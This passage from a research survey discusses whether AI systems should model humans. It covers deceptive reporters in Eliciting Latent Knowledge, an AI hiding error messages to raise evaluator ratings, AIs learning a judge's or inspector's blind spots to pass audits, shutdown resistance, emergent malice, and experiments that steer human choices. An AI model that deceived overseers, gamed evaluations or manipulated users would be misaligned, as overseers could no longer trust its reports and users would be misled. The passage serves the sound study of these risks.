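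But these figures are unreliable. A 2026 re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the network supplying the reward was never given the stories, so it could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model being trained received stories cut so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. With full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories short again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose.

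They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. But the original experiment is weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect, and we can't tell from it whether a jump from 5% to 60% is realistic.

### Worse failures

The second argument is about bugs, which developers may introduce even if their theory of safe AI is sound. Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer an AI with such a bug to know little about people, because the worst outcomes depend on that knowledge. In their example, a programmer gets a plus or minus sign wrong, and the AI pursues the opposite of its goal. An AI meant to solve puzzles would then avoid solving them, but one meant to satisfy human preferences would do whatever people most want to prevent.

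A bug could also lead an AI to hide what it is doing or to talk its operators out of stopping it. Both are easier for an AI that can predict what people will overlook and how they will react. Kumar and Garrabrant write that modelling people is "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change to the design could turn one into the other.

Outsiders could also try to control an AI that cares about people's welfare by threatening to hurt them. The same threat would have no effect on an AI that cares only about puzzles. This is as much a reason to protect the AI against blackmail as to keep it ignorant of people, and it assumes that the AI acts on its own judgment of what matters.

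The other two arguments depend on how closely a model resembles a person. People matter morally, partly because they can suffer, and a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might matter for the same reasons. A system that ran and deleted many such simulations might then do great harm, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called "mind crime". This argument hardly applies to the ten-parameter model of a four-in-a-row player, but nobody knows at what point, if any, a more detailed simulation would begin to matter morally.

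People also pursue goals, so a system that predicts them well may come to contain a part that pursues goals of its own that its developers never intended. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that modelling people made this only slightly more likely.

### The price of leaving people out

They also explain why human models are hard to avoid. First, it is hard to find a use for an AI without one. Even an excellent theorem prover can't identify which theorems would help anyone, so someone would have to turn each useful job into a precise problem that doesn't mention people. Second, information about people leaks into most tasks. Designing a transport system requires information about passengers, and even a collection of puzzles reveals something about the people who chose them.

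Third, precise instructions tend to leave out things people care about but forget to mention, and it is hard to see how a machine could fill the gaps without a model of the people who gave the instructions. Finally, human models may make AI perform better, for example because some jobs require humanlike reasoning. Kumar and Garrabrant did not consider their case decisive. They thought developers should decide early whether to use human models, because a human model is worth having only if it is very good.

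Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied at the time that the loss of performance was close to unavoidable. Shah treated information about what people want as bits, each of which halves the number of ways an AI might behave. Picking out the right one of 1,024 possible behaviours takes ten bits. A general rule such as "avoid large side effects" supplies only a few bits, and the most useful AI will be the one with the most bits. But an AI that knows in detail what people want has a human model.

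AI without human models would therefore be less useful, and most developers would have no reason to choose it. Shah thought that research on it would matter mainly if governments agreed to ban more dangerous designs, or if one developer got so far ahead that it could use even a weaker system to stop others from building dangerous ones. In the second case, the AI would have to help its developer gain enormous influence over the world without being able to predict how society would react. Shah considered this unlikely and preferred to accept that AI will contain human models and work on making them safe.

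### Thoughts about physics and thoughts about people

By February 2021, when he and Shah discussed the question in a recorded conversation, Garrabrant's main reason had shifted to oversight, meaning people's ability to look inside an AI and see what it is doing.

Suppose researchers have tools that reveal roughly what an AI is thinking about. If its task is to design a battery, any thought about its operators is a warning sign, and the researchers can stop the AI. But an AI that gives medical advice has to think about the patient all the time, so the researchers would have to tell "how can I explain this so that she understands?" from "how can I explain this so that she agrees?" Garrabrant thought that 20 years of work might make it possible to tell thought about physics from thought about people, but saw no hope of telling honest thought about people from manipulative thought.

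This led to a proposal for science-only AI. Developers would train a system to excel at science and engineering, keep it from learning about people, and use its discoveries to make the world safer. Garrabrant mentioned brain-scanning technology as one possible discovery but admitted to having no good account of how the plan would work in detail.

The proposal depends on three claims: that such an AI is possible, that its discoveries would be enough, and that it would be safer than the alternatives. Shah was somewhat more pessimistic than Garrabrant about each claim, but they disagreed mainly about the alternatives. If each claim independently had a 30% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only 2.7%. Pursuing the proposal at those odds is reasonable for someone who thinks everything else will fail, but not for someone who expects ordinary oversight to work. Shah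 thought the usual approach was over a hundred times more likely to succeed. Garrabrant wasn't sure which approach was safer and wanted researchers to try both.

Many plans for safe AI rely on human feedback, which seems to give every system trained this way a model of people. Shah argued that how much an AI learns about people depends more on its task than on how it is trained. People could train an AI to answer physics questions by marking its answers right or wrong, and it would learn little about them. But an AI that sells things needs to understand customers however it is trained.

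Garrabrant pointed out that safety researchers usually want feedback on an AI's reasoning as well as its answers, so that they can catch bad reasoning that happens to produce a good answer. Feedback on reasoning reveals much more about the people who give it, including which arguments they find convincing and which steps they skip. Shah conceded this and, using numbers made up for illustration, guessed that it might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, and a sales system perhaps 1% more.

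Giving an AI feedback on its reasoning teaches it about the people judging it, but without that feedback it must find its own way of reasoning by trial and error, and developers may be unable to follow the result. Garrabrant regarded these as different kinds of risk and did not claim to know which was greater.

Shah thought the balance shifts as AI becomes more capable. A science-only system somewhat better than human scientists might be fairly safe, because a system that knows nothing about people can't easily trick them. A vastly more capable one that wanted more resources would have a reason to learn about the people who controlled those resources. It could learn quickly, and nobody would have trained it to be helpful. Shah was therefore more afraid of such a system than of an equally capable one that had learned from human oversight. Garrabrant agreed that science-only AI could not be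 a permanent solution.

This is a serious weakness in the proposal, since an AI's ignorance of people protects them only until it learns about them. The weakness doesn't undermine the most practical idea in the exchange, which is Shah's. He favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, which developers can do without first settling whether AI should contain human models.

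### Would an imitator contain a hidden agent?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) respond to the worry about unexpected agents by considering an AI that has learned only to imitate people. They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that few people would let everyone die if they had it. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and training pushes an AI like this to imitate people well.

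Cohen and Hutter then examine six arguments for the opposite conclusion, most of which involve a part of the AI that takes over the rest. One argument is that accurate prediction requires computation, so some part of the system may have to choose what to compute next. Its goal would be accurate prediction, and it might seize the world's computers to achieve that. They reply that this part's choices have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to, so the simplest account of their effects ends when that calculation ends. To make plans about the outside world, the part would need a more complicated theory, for which it has no evidence.

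Another argument concerns a hidden agent that imitates people during training to avoid being changed, then pursues its own goal after release. Such a system would need one part to predict what a person would do and another to decide whether to follow that prediction. During training, the second part would always have to follow it. Cohen and Hutter argue that a fixed rule to follow the prediction would work just as well, so training would tend to gradually remove the agent and use its capacity for something more helpful. They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

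Their basic argument is strongest when the imitator stays in situations like those in its training data. We know little from human history about what an ordinary person would do with sudden, overwhelming power, so an AI in that position would have no example to imitate. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) studied an imitator that can deal with unfamiliar situations by handing decisions back to the person it is learning from. They proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the person in charge throughout, there is a limit on how likely it can be with the imitator in charge. The imitator also needs to ask for help less and less often.

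The larger problem is that the best language models are no longer pure imitators. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), developers train a model to predict text, then train it to earn rewards, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier predictions. This is the same compromise as human-anchored planning in Diplomacy, so the same formula applies.

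Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to a person taking some drastic action. If that action has a value of 1, everything else has a value of 0, and λ (the weight of the penalty for departing from what people do) is 0.1, the model takes the action 69% of the time. A small gap between the reward and what developers want can therefore undo the safety gained by imitating people. Cohen and colleagues show that the penalty is not a reliable safeguard for very capable systems. The reply to Kumar and Garrabrant therefore applies much better to the first stage of training than to the second.

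### Answering as a person would

Asking an AI questions is an obvious way to check it, but an AI with a good model of humans might tell people what they would have believed anyway. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) makes this worry precise with the example of a vault that holds a diamond.

An AI operates the vault's locks and other machinery. It predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and picks a sequence whose video looks good to the owners. Some sequences protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly in the second case, the AI must in some sense represent the fact that the camera no longer shows the room. The owners would like to learn this by asking the AI, "Is the diamond still there?"

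They therefore add a part called a reporter and train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do well:

- A direct translator looks up where the AI's own model of the world places the diamond and puts that into words.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and says that.

In the training cases, people can tell what happened, so the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers. But when the thief uses a trick that no person could spot, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

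Even training data without mistakes give no reason to prefer the direct translator, which reports honestly, over the human simulator. Mistakes in the data make training favour the simulator. If people label 1,000 cases and get ten wrong, the direct translator's answers differ from the labels ten times, while a perfect human simulator's answers always match them.

The Alignment Research Center, the research group that Christiano and colleagues belonged to, ran a contest that produced many suggestions for fixing this. One was to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the AI's internal state, since a human simulator needs only the video. *ELK prize results* explains how a dishonest reporter could get around this. It could use the internal state as a source of randomness to choose among stories that a person would find plausible. Its answers would then vary with the internal state without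 revealing anything about it.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the problem into mathematics. They define an honest answer as the one that the AI's own model of the world makes most probable. They call a system that answers with the judge's best guess an evaluation simulator, and prove two results about it:

1. If the judge makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every sufficiently capable system will become an evaluation simulator.
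2. If the judge makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce an evaluation simulator, unless something in the method favours honest systems over other equally capable ones.

Suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or faulty without making a mistake. An AI trained on these labels may have learned to find faults in general, or only the faults this engineer would notice. Testing the AI would reveal which only if some of the test programs had faults too subtle for the engineer to catch.

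The second result rules out a guarantee but does not show how often training goes wrong. The proofs also concern idealised systems that act optimally in every situation. They do not rule out methods that examine how an AI reaches its answers, and some evidence suggests that such methods could detect information the answers don't reveal. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites studies in which signals inside a language model predicted whether a statement was true even when the model's text was misleading. It proposes training a model with judges of varying quality, telling the model how good each judge is, and then asking for the answer that an ideal judge would reward. However, the model may not extend the pattern correctly to a judge better than any used in training.

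These results support Kumar and Garrabrant's audit argument but weaken the case for their remedy. The proofs don't require the judge to be a person, so if developers replace human judges with a network, a capable AI can learn that network's weaknesses instead. An AI with no knowledge of people could therefore still learn to give false answers that pass the check.

### Does the case apply to cognitive science?

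In the 2021 conversation, Garrabrant was not very worried about algorithms merely inspired by people, because someone can borrow a good idea from human thinking without giving an AI information about its users. Garrabrant also doubted that human decisions offer much more inspiration than theories of ideal decision-making, though Shah tentatively disagreed.

By this standard, a lot of cognitive science is harmless. Multitask preplay is based on how people prepare for future errands, but an agent that uses it to navigate a Minecraft world has no information about any person. The same goes for means–ends analysis, which came from studies of human problem solving and works equally well in a machine that has never encountered a person.

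The arguments apply to models that predict people's judgments, and most directly to models of what people overlook. The four-in-a-row model estimates how often a player misses a threat, so a program could use it to set traps. Ho and colleagues predicted which obstacles in a maze people would fail to notice. A similar theory for engineering drawings would let an AI predict which flaws an inspector was likely to miss, and so get them past an audit. The inspector could use the same theory to decide what to check twice. Who benefits more depends on whether the AI can choose its design after learning the theory and whether the inspector can change the checks afterwards.

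Some models describe persuasion itself. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) simulates how people's beliefs shift during a conversation with someone trying to change their minds. A system that contains such a model is modeling people, not merely inspired by them.

Theory of mind falls in between. Inverse planning is a general method, and a robot could use it to predict other robots, but engineers value it mainly because it infers what a person wants and believes. An AI that can learn about people quickly may soon know a lot about them, even if it starts with no information about anyone in particular.

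### What survives now that AI learns from human text?

Kumar and Garrabrant expected that an AI trained on human text and video would be much more likely to develop models of people than one trained in an artificial world. Developers chose to train the leading AI systems on human text. A system that predicts what people write has to learn a lot about what they know, want and find convincing, so avoiding models of people is no longer an option for these systems.

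Garrabrant's proposal for oversight is weakened the most, because an alarm that sounds whenever an AI thinks about people would sound constantly in a chatbot. It might still work in specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and which Shah cited as proof that AI can do excellent science without modelling people. For general-purpose assistants, researchers would have to tell honest thought about people from manipulative thought. Garrabrant thought this task hopeless, but did not prove that future research would fail at it.

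The audit argument matters more than it did in 2019, because the second row of the table now describes the normal case. Developers can also do more about it than about the other arguments, since it depends on what the AI has learned about a particular judge. They can check the AI's work in ways that don't depend on human approval. A program can verify a mathematical proof line by line, however persuasive the proof sounds, and a trial bus route shows whether passengers arrive on time. Many important tasks have no such test. Nobody can run a trial of a 30-year pension policy before adopting it, so people still depend on judges whose weaknesses an AI may have learned from their writing.

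Even when an AI already has a rough model of humans, adding a better one can increase the risk, depending largely on whether developers train the AI against it. Training an assistant with a user simulator involves the kind of repeated testing against a human model that Kumar and Garrabrant warned about. The more closely the simulator resembles real users, the better the assistant will learn what satisfies them, and the less reliably their satisfaction will indicate that its help is good.

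This is another reason to judge a tutor trained on simulated students by what real students can later do without it, rather than by the ratings they give it. That test is an independent audit only if the company hasn't also trained the tutor with predicted test results as its reward.

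## Does aligning AI require good models of people?

Aligning an AI means getting it to act on what people want, which is hard if it knows nothing about them. Writing the goal down in advance often fails. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns points for cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again.

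They proposed what researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and an AI act in the same environment and share a score that depends on the person's goal. The person knows the goal, but the AI starts with only a probability for each goal the person might have. Together they try to maximise the expected value of this sum:

sum over steps t of γ^t × R(state, person's action, AI's action; θ)

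Here θ is the person's goal, R is the reward at each step, and γ discounts distant rewards, as it did in preplay. The AI does not adopt the person's desires as its own. For example, a robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for the owner, not to want coffee.

### Why uncertainty makes an AI ask

Suppose an assistant thinks a user probably wants a folder of old photos deleted. Deleting the folder is worth 10 points to the user if the assistant is right and −60 if it is wrong, and answering a question is worth −1.

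| | Assistant is 80% sure | Assistant is 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Delete now | −4 | 9.3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 7 | 8.9 |

An assistant that is 80% sure the user wants the photos deleted should ask first. It also has a reason to let the user stop it, because a user who tries to switch it off probably knows something about the goal that it doesn't. But an assistant that is 99% sure should delete the photos without asking, even if it is confident only because it misread the user. This protection therefore depends on how well the AI models the way people's behaviour reveals what they want.

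The shared score also gives the person a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person can make two office supplies, after which a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips. A robot that saw this might infer a strong preference and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.52 = 47.8. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot can infer that the two are worth about the same and make 50 of each, for a total of 51. The person's own two items are then worth 0.04 less, but the total is more than 3 points higher. Like the listener in RSA, the robot has to infer why the person chose this action over the others available.

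According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), finding the best strategies in the general case takes too much computation to do while a robot is working, though an exact solution is possible in some games where a single step resolves the robot's uncertainty. For pairs who interact repeatedly, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives fast learning methods that in the long run earn at least about 63% of what the best pair of strategies would have earned. No fast method can guarantee more unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

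### Building houses in Minecraft

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The pair gains a point for each correct change to a block and loses a point for each wrong one.

With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its early changes were wrong. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts which block belongs in each location and what the person will do next, and a separate search program uses those predictions to choose the assistant's actions during training.

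The assistant also needed a simulated person to practise with. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared several kinds of human model. The table uses the same prediction score as the Centaur study, so lower is better:

| Builder working alone | Prediction score | House completed after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Program trained to build as well as possible | 6.85 | 97% |
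| Imitation of people | 1.89 | 17% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 44% |
| Real people | – | 42% |

The imitation model predicted the next action best, but it built too slowly, probably because its small errors added up. The combined model, a form of the human-anchored planning used in Diplomacy, predicted slightly less well but built at a human pace. Models of this kind also tended to produce the best assistants. For training an assistant, a human model's realism over a whole task seems to matter more than its accuracy in predicting the next action.

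With this simulated builder, the assistant reduced the builder's actions from 245 per house to 179 and built 26% of the house itself. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper reduced them only to 241. In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times, once for practice, then alone or with different helpers. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They needed significantly fewer block changes with AssistanceZero than alone. When AssistanceZero built the walls too high and the person broke a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

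These results show that assistance games can work at a much larger scale than before. They are weaker evidence that the method beats the usual way of training chatbots. The assistant trained by imitation learned from only a few sessions, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they thought would be hard to apply to the game.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the score depends on the person's real goal and not on their approval. In Minecraft, the training program could calculate that score from the blueprint, but most real tasks have no blueprint. For chatbots, they suggest that another language model could judge the result against a description of the task. An assistant could learn that judge's weaknesses, which is why independent audits are desirable. Hidden tests are a better substitute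 where they exist, because a coding assistant scored on tests the user can't see has a reason to fix bugs the user would never notice.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Ho and Griffiths point out that designers of interactive systems often assume people are rational apart from some randomness. When this assumption is wrong, a system can infer the opposite of what a person prefers.

Suppose an office worker chooses between printing in black and white (option A) and in colour (option B), and picks colour 60% of the time. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, the difference in value is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

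value of B − value of A = log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

An assistant would conclude that the worker prefers colour. But suppose colour is the printer's default, which adds 1 unit to its pull without making the worker value it more. The real difference in value is then 0.405 − 1 = −0.595, so the worker prefers black and white. Recording another 10,000 print jobs under the same default would only make the assistant more confident in the wrong answer.

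Changing the default would help distinguish the worker from someone who really preferred colour and ignored defaults. If black and white became the default and had the same pull, the worker would choose colour only 17% of the time, while the other person would still choose it 60% of the time. A psychologist who has measured the effect of defaults can therefore give the assistant information it could not get from the original print jobs.

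### Preferences and mistakes

Even that experiment leaves open whether the worker follows the default out of inattention or because they value not having to think about printer settings, since both could produce exactly the same choices. The difference matters because the assistant should correct for inattention but respect the wish to be left alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function.

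Take a player who loses a game of four-in-a-row after failing to block three in a row. At least four explanations fit the player's moves perfectly:

- The player wanted to win and overlooked the threat.
- The player wanted to make exactly these moves and is perfectly rational.
- The player wanted to avoid exactly these moves and is perfectly irrational.
- The player wanted nothing and makes these moves regardless.

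Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the data, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. The last three explanations need little more than a description of the moves, while the sensible one also has to specify realistic human biases. Another explanation, with exactly the opposite reward, is about as simple as the sensible one.

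The argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, and nobody has a precise definition of "reasonable". Inferring preferences could still work in practice, but the argument shows that it needs assumptions that no amount of behavioural data can supply, such as that people usually want to win the games they play. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

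Resource rationality might supply some of them by explaining which apparent mistakes come from limited time or memory. Armstrong and Mindermann considered this extremely difficult in practice. They also objected that the approach wrongly assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for. Cognitive scientists can still narrow the options. For example, eye tracking could show that the losing player never looked at the threat, which would make an oversight more plausible. But someone still has to decide that an oversight counts as a mistake.

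### How accurate does the model need to be?

No model of people will be perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in inferring what people want. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The discouraging result concerns actions on a continuous scale, such as steering angles. For any set of recorded actions, a person could behave almost exactly as the model assumes and the AI could still get their goal badly wrong. The researchers constructed such a person by changing the behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, and that pattern is unlikely to arise by chance.

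The encouraging result needs an assumption about how smoothly behaviour changes with the goal. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable to them must never make them switch to vanilla. Under this assumption:

expected squared error in the inferred goal ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

The constant c is larger when people's behaviour reveals more about their goals. In the printer example, ignoring the default gives a divergence of 0.12 and a squared error of 1. A model that accounts for half the default's effect reduces the divergence to 0.03 and the squared error to 0.25, and gives the correct conclusion that the worker prefers black and white. The researchers also found no large errors from small divergences in grid worlds and a lunar landing game, including with recordings of real people.

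Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They worked out how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes unacceptably wrong, and found that very small mistakes in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. For example, being slightly wrong about how heavily a person discounts the future can be enough.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Hong and colleagues assume smooth behaviour and enough data to identify a single goal. They also measure the error in the inferred goal, not the harm an AI would do by pursuing it, and acknowledge that some environments greatly magnify small errors. Better models of people are therefore worth having, but an engineer can't assume that a model with a good prediction score is safe to act on.

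### What the evaluator didn't see

People who rate an AI's work can also mislead it, even if they are honest and careful, because they often see only part of what happened. In 2024, Leon Lang and colleagues proved that training on such ratings can reward an AI for making its work look better than it is, or for wasting effort on showing raters that it did well.

Suppose an AI installs software and an evaluator rates the AI by reading the log. If the log contains an error message, the evaluator knows the installation failed and gives the AI a rating of 0. If the log contains no error message, the evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance the installation worked and gives the AI a rating of 0.9. An AI whose installation failed can therefore raise its rating from 0 to 0.9 by hiding the error message.

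Developers could correct for this if they knew what the evaluator believed. They would treat the rating as an average over the outcomes the evaluator had in mind:

0.9 = 0.9 × value of success + 0.1 × value of failure

The ratings of logs with error messages show that a failure is worth 0, so a success must be worth 1. If developers reward the AI according to these values and the real outcome, it gains nothing by hiding the message. But they still need a way to find out whether the installation worked. The correction also fails if every failure in the data was hidden, because the equation would then hold if a success were worth 1 and a failure 0, but also if a success were worth 0.8 and a failure 1.8.

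Modeling each evaluator's beliefs exactly is unrealistic. Lang and Patrick Forré later proposed a model flexible enough to include the evaluator's real beliefs among many possibilities, and suggested building it from a large pretrained AI model. The proposal is still mainly theoretical. Developers would also need a model of what evaluators overlook, and would have to use it to interpret the ratings without letting the AI under training exploit it.

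### Simulating a particular person

An AI that copied a person would not need to separate their preferences from their mistakes, because it would copy both. In *A human simulator is a minimal example of a capable, aligned AI*, Biddulph (2026) argues that an AI that simulated someone as closely as possible would be trivially aligned with that person. Language models trained only to predict text already simulate people roughly, and Biddulph thinks a little more training could make one simulate a particular person reliably.

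The proposal builds on *Guardian Angels*, a 2026 essay by the writer Gwern, who has founded a start-up to develop the idea. Each user would have a model that emulates their personality and values, does work for them and screens their messages for scams. It would learn from corrections and ask the user when unsure, as in an assistance game. Gwern concedes that this does not solve the larger alignment problem. According to the essay, GPT-5.5 Pro also imitates Gwern's writing worse than GPT-3 did in 2020, so the extra training may not be as easy as Biddulph hopes.

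*Turing test passing AI implies aligned AI* sets a stricter standard for a successful copy of a person. Human judges working with an enormous computer must be unable to tell the copy's output from the person's over about a year of life, including when the person is sleepy or slightly drunk. Large organisations of such copies would form an aligned superintelligence.

But, as with Cohen and Hutter's imitator, the copies would have no example to follow if they suddenly gained great power. They would also share blind spots, so a hundred copies checking one another's work could miss mistakes that a hundred different people might catch. And a copy of the office worker would go on printing in colour 60% of the time, because it would inherit the worker's behaviour even when that differs from what the worker values.

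Biddulph warns that powerful human simulators could be "very harmful and destabilizing" and wants a society-wide discussion before anyone deploys them. One danger is that a copy of a cruel or reckless person would be aligned with that person. *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* makes a similar point about human-like AI in general, which would understand human morals very well but, like people, could not be relied on to follow them under pressure. If its abilities were also comparable to people's, police and other institutions could probably still control it. Controlling the fast, cheap copies Biddulph has in mind would be much harder.

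Biddulph also assumes that the most capable AIs are pure simulators, but developers could train a simulator further with reinforcement learning. As the earlier calculation about drastic actions showed, this training can make an imitator do things that the person it imitates would almost never do.

### Assistants as characters

Existing assistants may already work a little like this, except that they simulate a character instead of a real person. In the Anthropic post *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters as it learns to predict text, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with it.

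The best evidence comes from training with unexpected side effects. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people. The persona selection model explains this as training favoring the sort of character who would secretly put security holes in someone's program, and such a character is plausibly malicious. When the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the same training did not make the model broadly malicious, since writing such code on request is merely obedient.

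Studies of models' internal activity provide similar evidence. In GPT-4o, a pattern of activity that strongly controlled this malicious behaviour also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that current tools may be better at finding patterns left over from early training than those that form later, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

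They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. Assistants have made unhuman mistakes, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these to a model simulating the character badly. This is plausible, but a theory that can explain every unhuman act as bad simulation is hard to refute. For safety, it matters more whether the underlying model could pursue goals of its own, separate from any character's.

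If the theory is mostly right, developers can make assistants safer by giving them better characters to draw on, for example by adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which including more descriptions of well-behaved AI in early training made the assistant behave better. But copying people closely is not always desirable. Few human characters are comfortable being switched off or modified, so developers who want an assistant to accept this may have to invent a character who does.

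*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that an AI with motivations quite unlike a person's could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. It would need to understand people well enough to interpret the instructions, even if it didn't share its user's values. For instance, an assistant told to "clean up my photos" should realise that the user probably doesn't want to lose the only copy of their wedding album.

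## Can models of people be used to manipulate or identify them?

An assistant that works out that a user wrongly believes a museum is open on Mondays can correct the belief or take advantage of it. Collins and colleagues want AI partners to contain explicit models of their users, but they acknowledge that models of humans are "inherently dual-use" because people can also use them to mislead, surveil or manipulate others. They add that an assistant may seem to serve its user while really serving someone more powerful. They don't estimate how great the danger is, but several experiments now give a rough idea.

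### Turning inference around

In inverse planning, an observer sees an action and infers the goal behind it. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, reversed this to create animations. Their program starts with the belief that the audience should end up with and searches for the actions that would produce it:

chosen action = the action with the highest P(intended belief | action)

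They give the example of a baby who might want a cupcake or some candy. Crawling south suits either goal. Crawling west is a slightly worse way to reach the cupcake and a much worse way to reach the candy. With invented numbers and equal priors, the softmax rule and Bayes' rule might give:

| Move | Probability if the baby wants the cupcake | Probability if the baby wants the candy | Audience's belief in the cupcake |
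|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| West | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.88 |

A baby with no audience would usually go south, but an animator who wants viewers to think the baby wants the cupcake should send the baby west. The calculation works whether or not the baby wants the cupcake, so a baby who wanted the candy could mislead a watching parent by crawling west first.

Chandra and colleagues tested the method on 98 people, using cartoons of a robot and a walking cube of cheese in a kitchen. When the robot was meant to look as if it was helping the cheese, an average of 73% of viewers thought it was helping if the program had chosen the movements with an audience in mind, compared with 6% if the characters simply pursued their goals efficiently. The advantage was smaller for a robot meant to seem to get in the cheese's way (62% against 29%), and there was none for a robot meant to seem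 indifferent.

Another experiment made viewers believe something false. An animated lamp hopped up a hill, pulling a lightweight box but moving as if the box were heavy. The 35 participants, who didn't know that the lamp could pretend, compared pairs of animations. Of them, 95.7% thought the pretending lamp's box was heavier than an identical one, and 68.6% thought it was heavier than a box that weighed five times as much.

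People who watch a cartoon expect illusions, so this is very different from fraud. The method also relied on exact calculations over a handful of possible goals, and the amount of computation grows quickly as the scene becomes more complicated. But it shows that a theory of how people interpret actions can be used to produce false beliefs with little change to the mathematics. Chandra and colleagues cite work by other researchers that makes a robot's intentions easier for people to read, and work that helps agents hide their intentions from an opponent.

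### Steering choices in the laboratory

The most direct test of whether a model of people can steer what they do comes from Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They first recorded people doing a simple task and trained a small neural network to predict their choices. A second system then practised on this simulated person until it could push the choices towards a target. Finally, the researchers used the second system on new people. They did this for three tasks:

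| Task | People who supplied data for the model | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares to find rewards | 484 | 157 | People chose the target square 70% of the time |
| Pressing a key for common shapes but not for rare ones | 770 | 139 | People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
| Investing money with a partner who may return some of it | 232 | 209 with a selfish system, 155 with a fair one | The selfish system earned more, and the fair one left smaller gaps in earnings |

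In the first task, the system had to allocate the same number of rewards to both squares and could choose only when each reward was available. A person with no preference would have chosen each square half the time, so choosing one 70% of the time is a large bias. The effect on errors in the second task was modest. In the third, the researchers used the same model of people to pursue two opposite aims, and the fair version shows that steering people can benefit them.

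The result depended on having a good model. When the researchers took a system built to steer a standard learning algorithm and tried it on their simulated people, the bias was only 58%. They argue that steering is a demanding test of a theory because the theory has to predict what people do in unusual situations.

Yet a much simpler method has worked equally well. In an international competition based on the squares task, researchers submitted rules for allocating the rewards, and the organisers tested them on 3,521 people. The most successful entry, which Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, was written by hand, without a learned model of people. Its designers worked from a hunch that people are drawn to regular patterns, and their rule produced an average bias of 69.8%.

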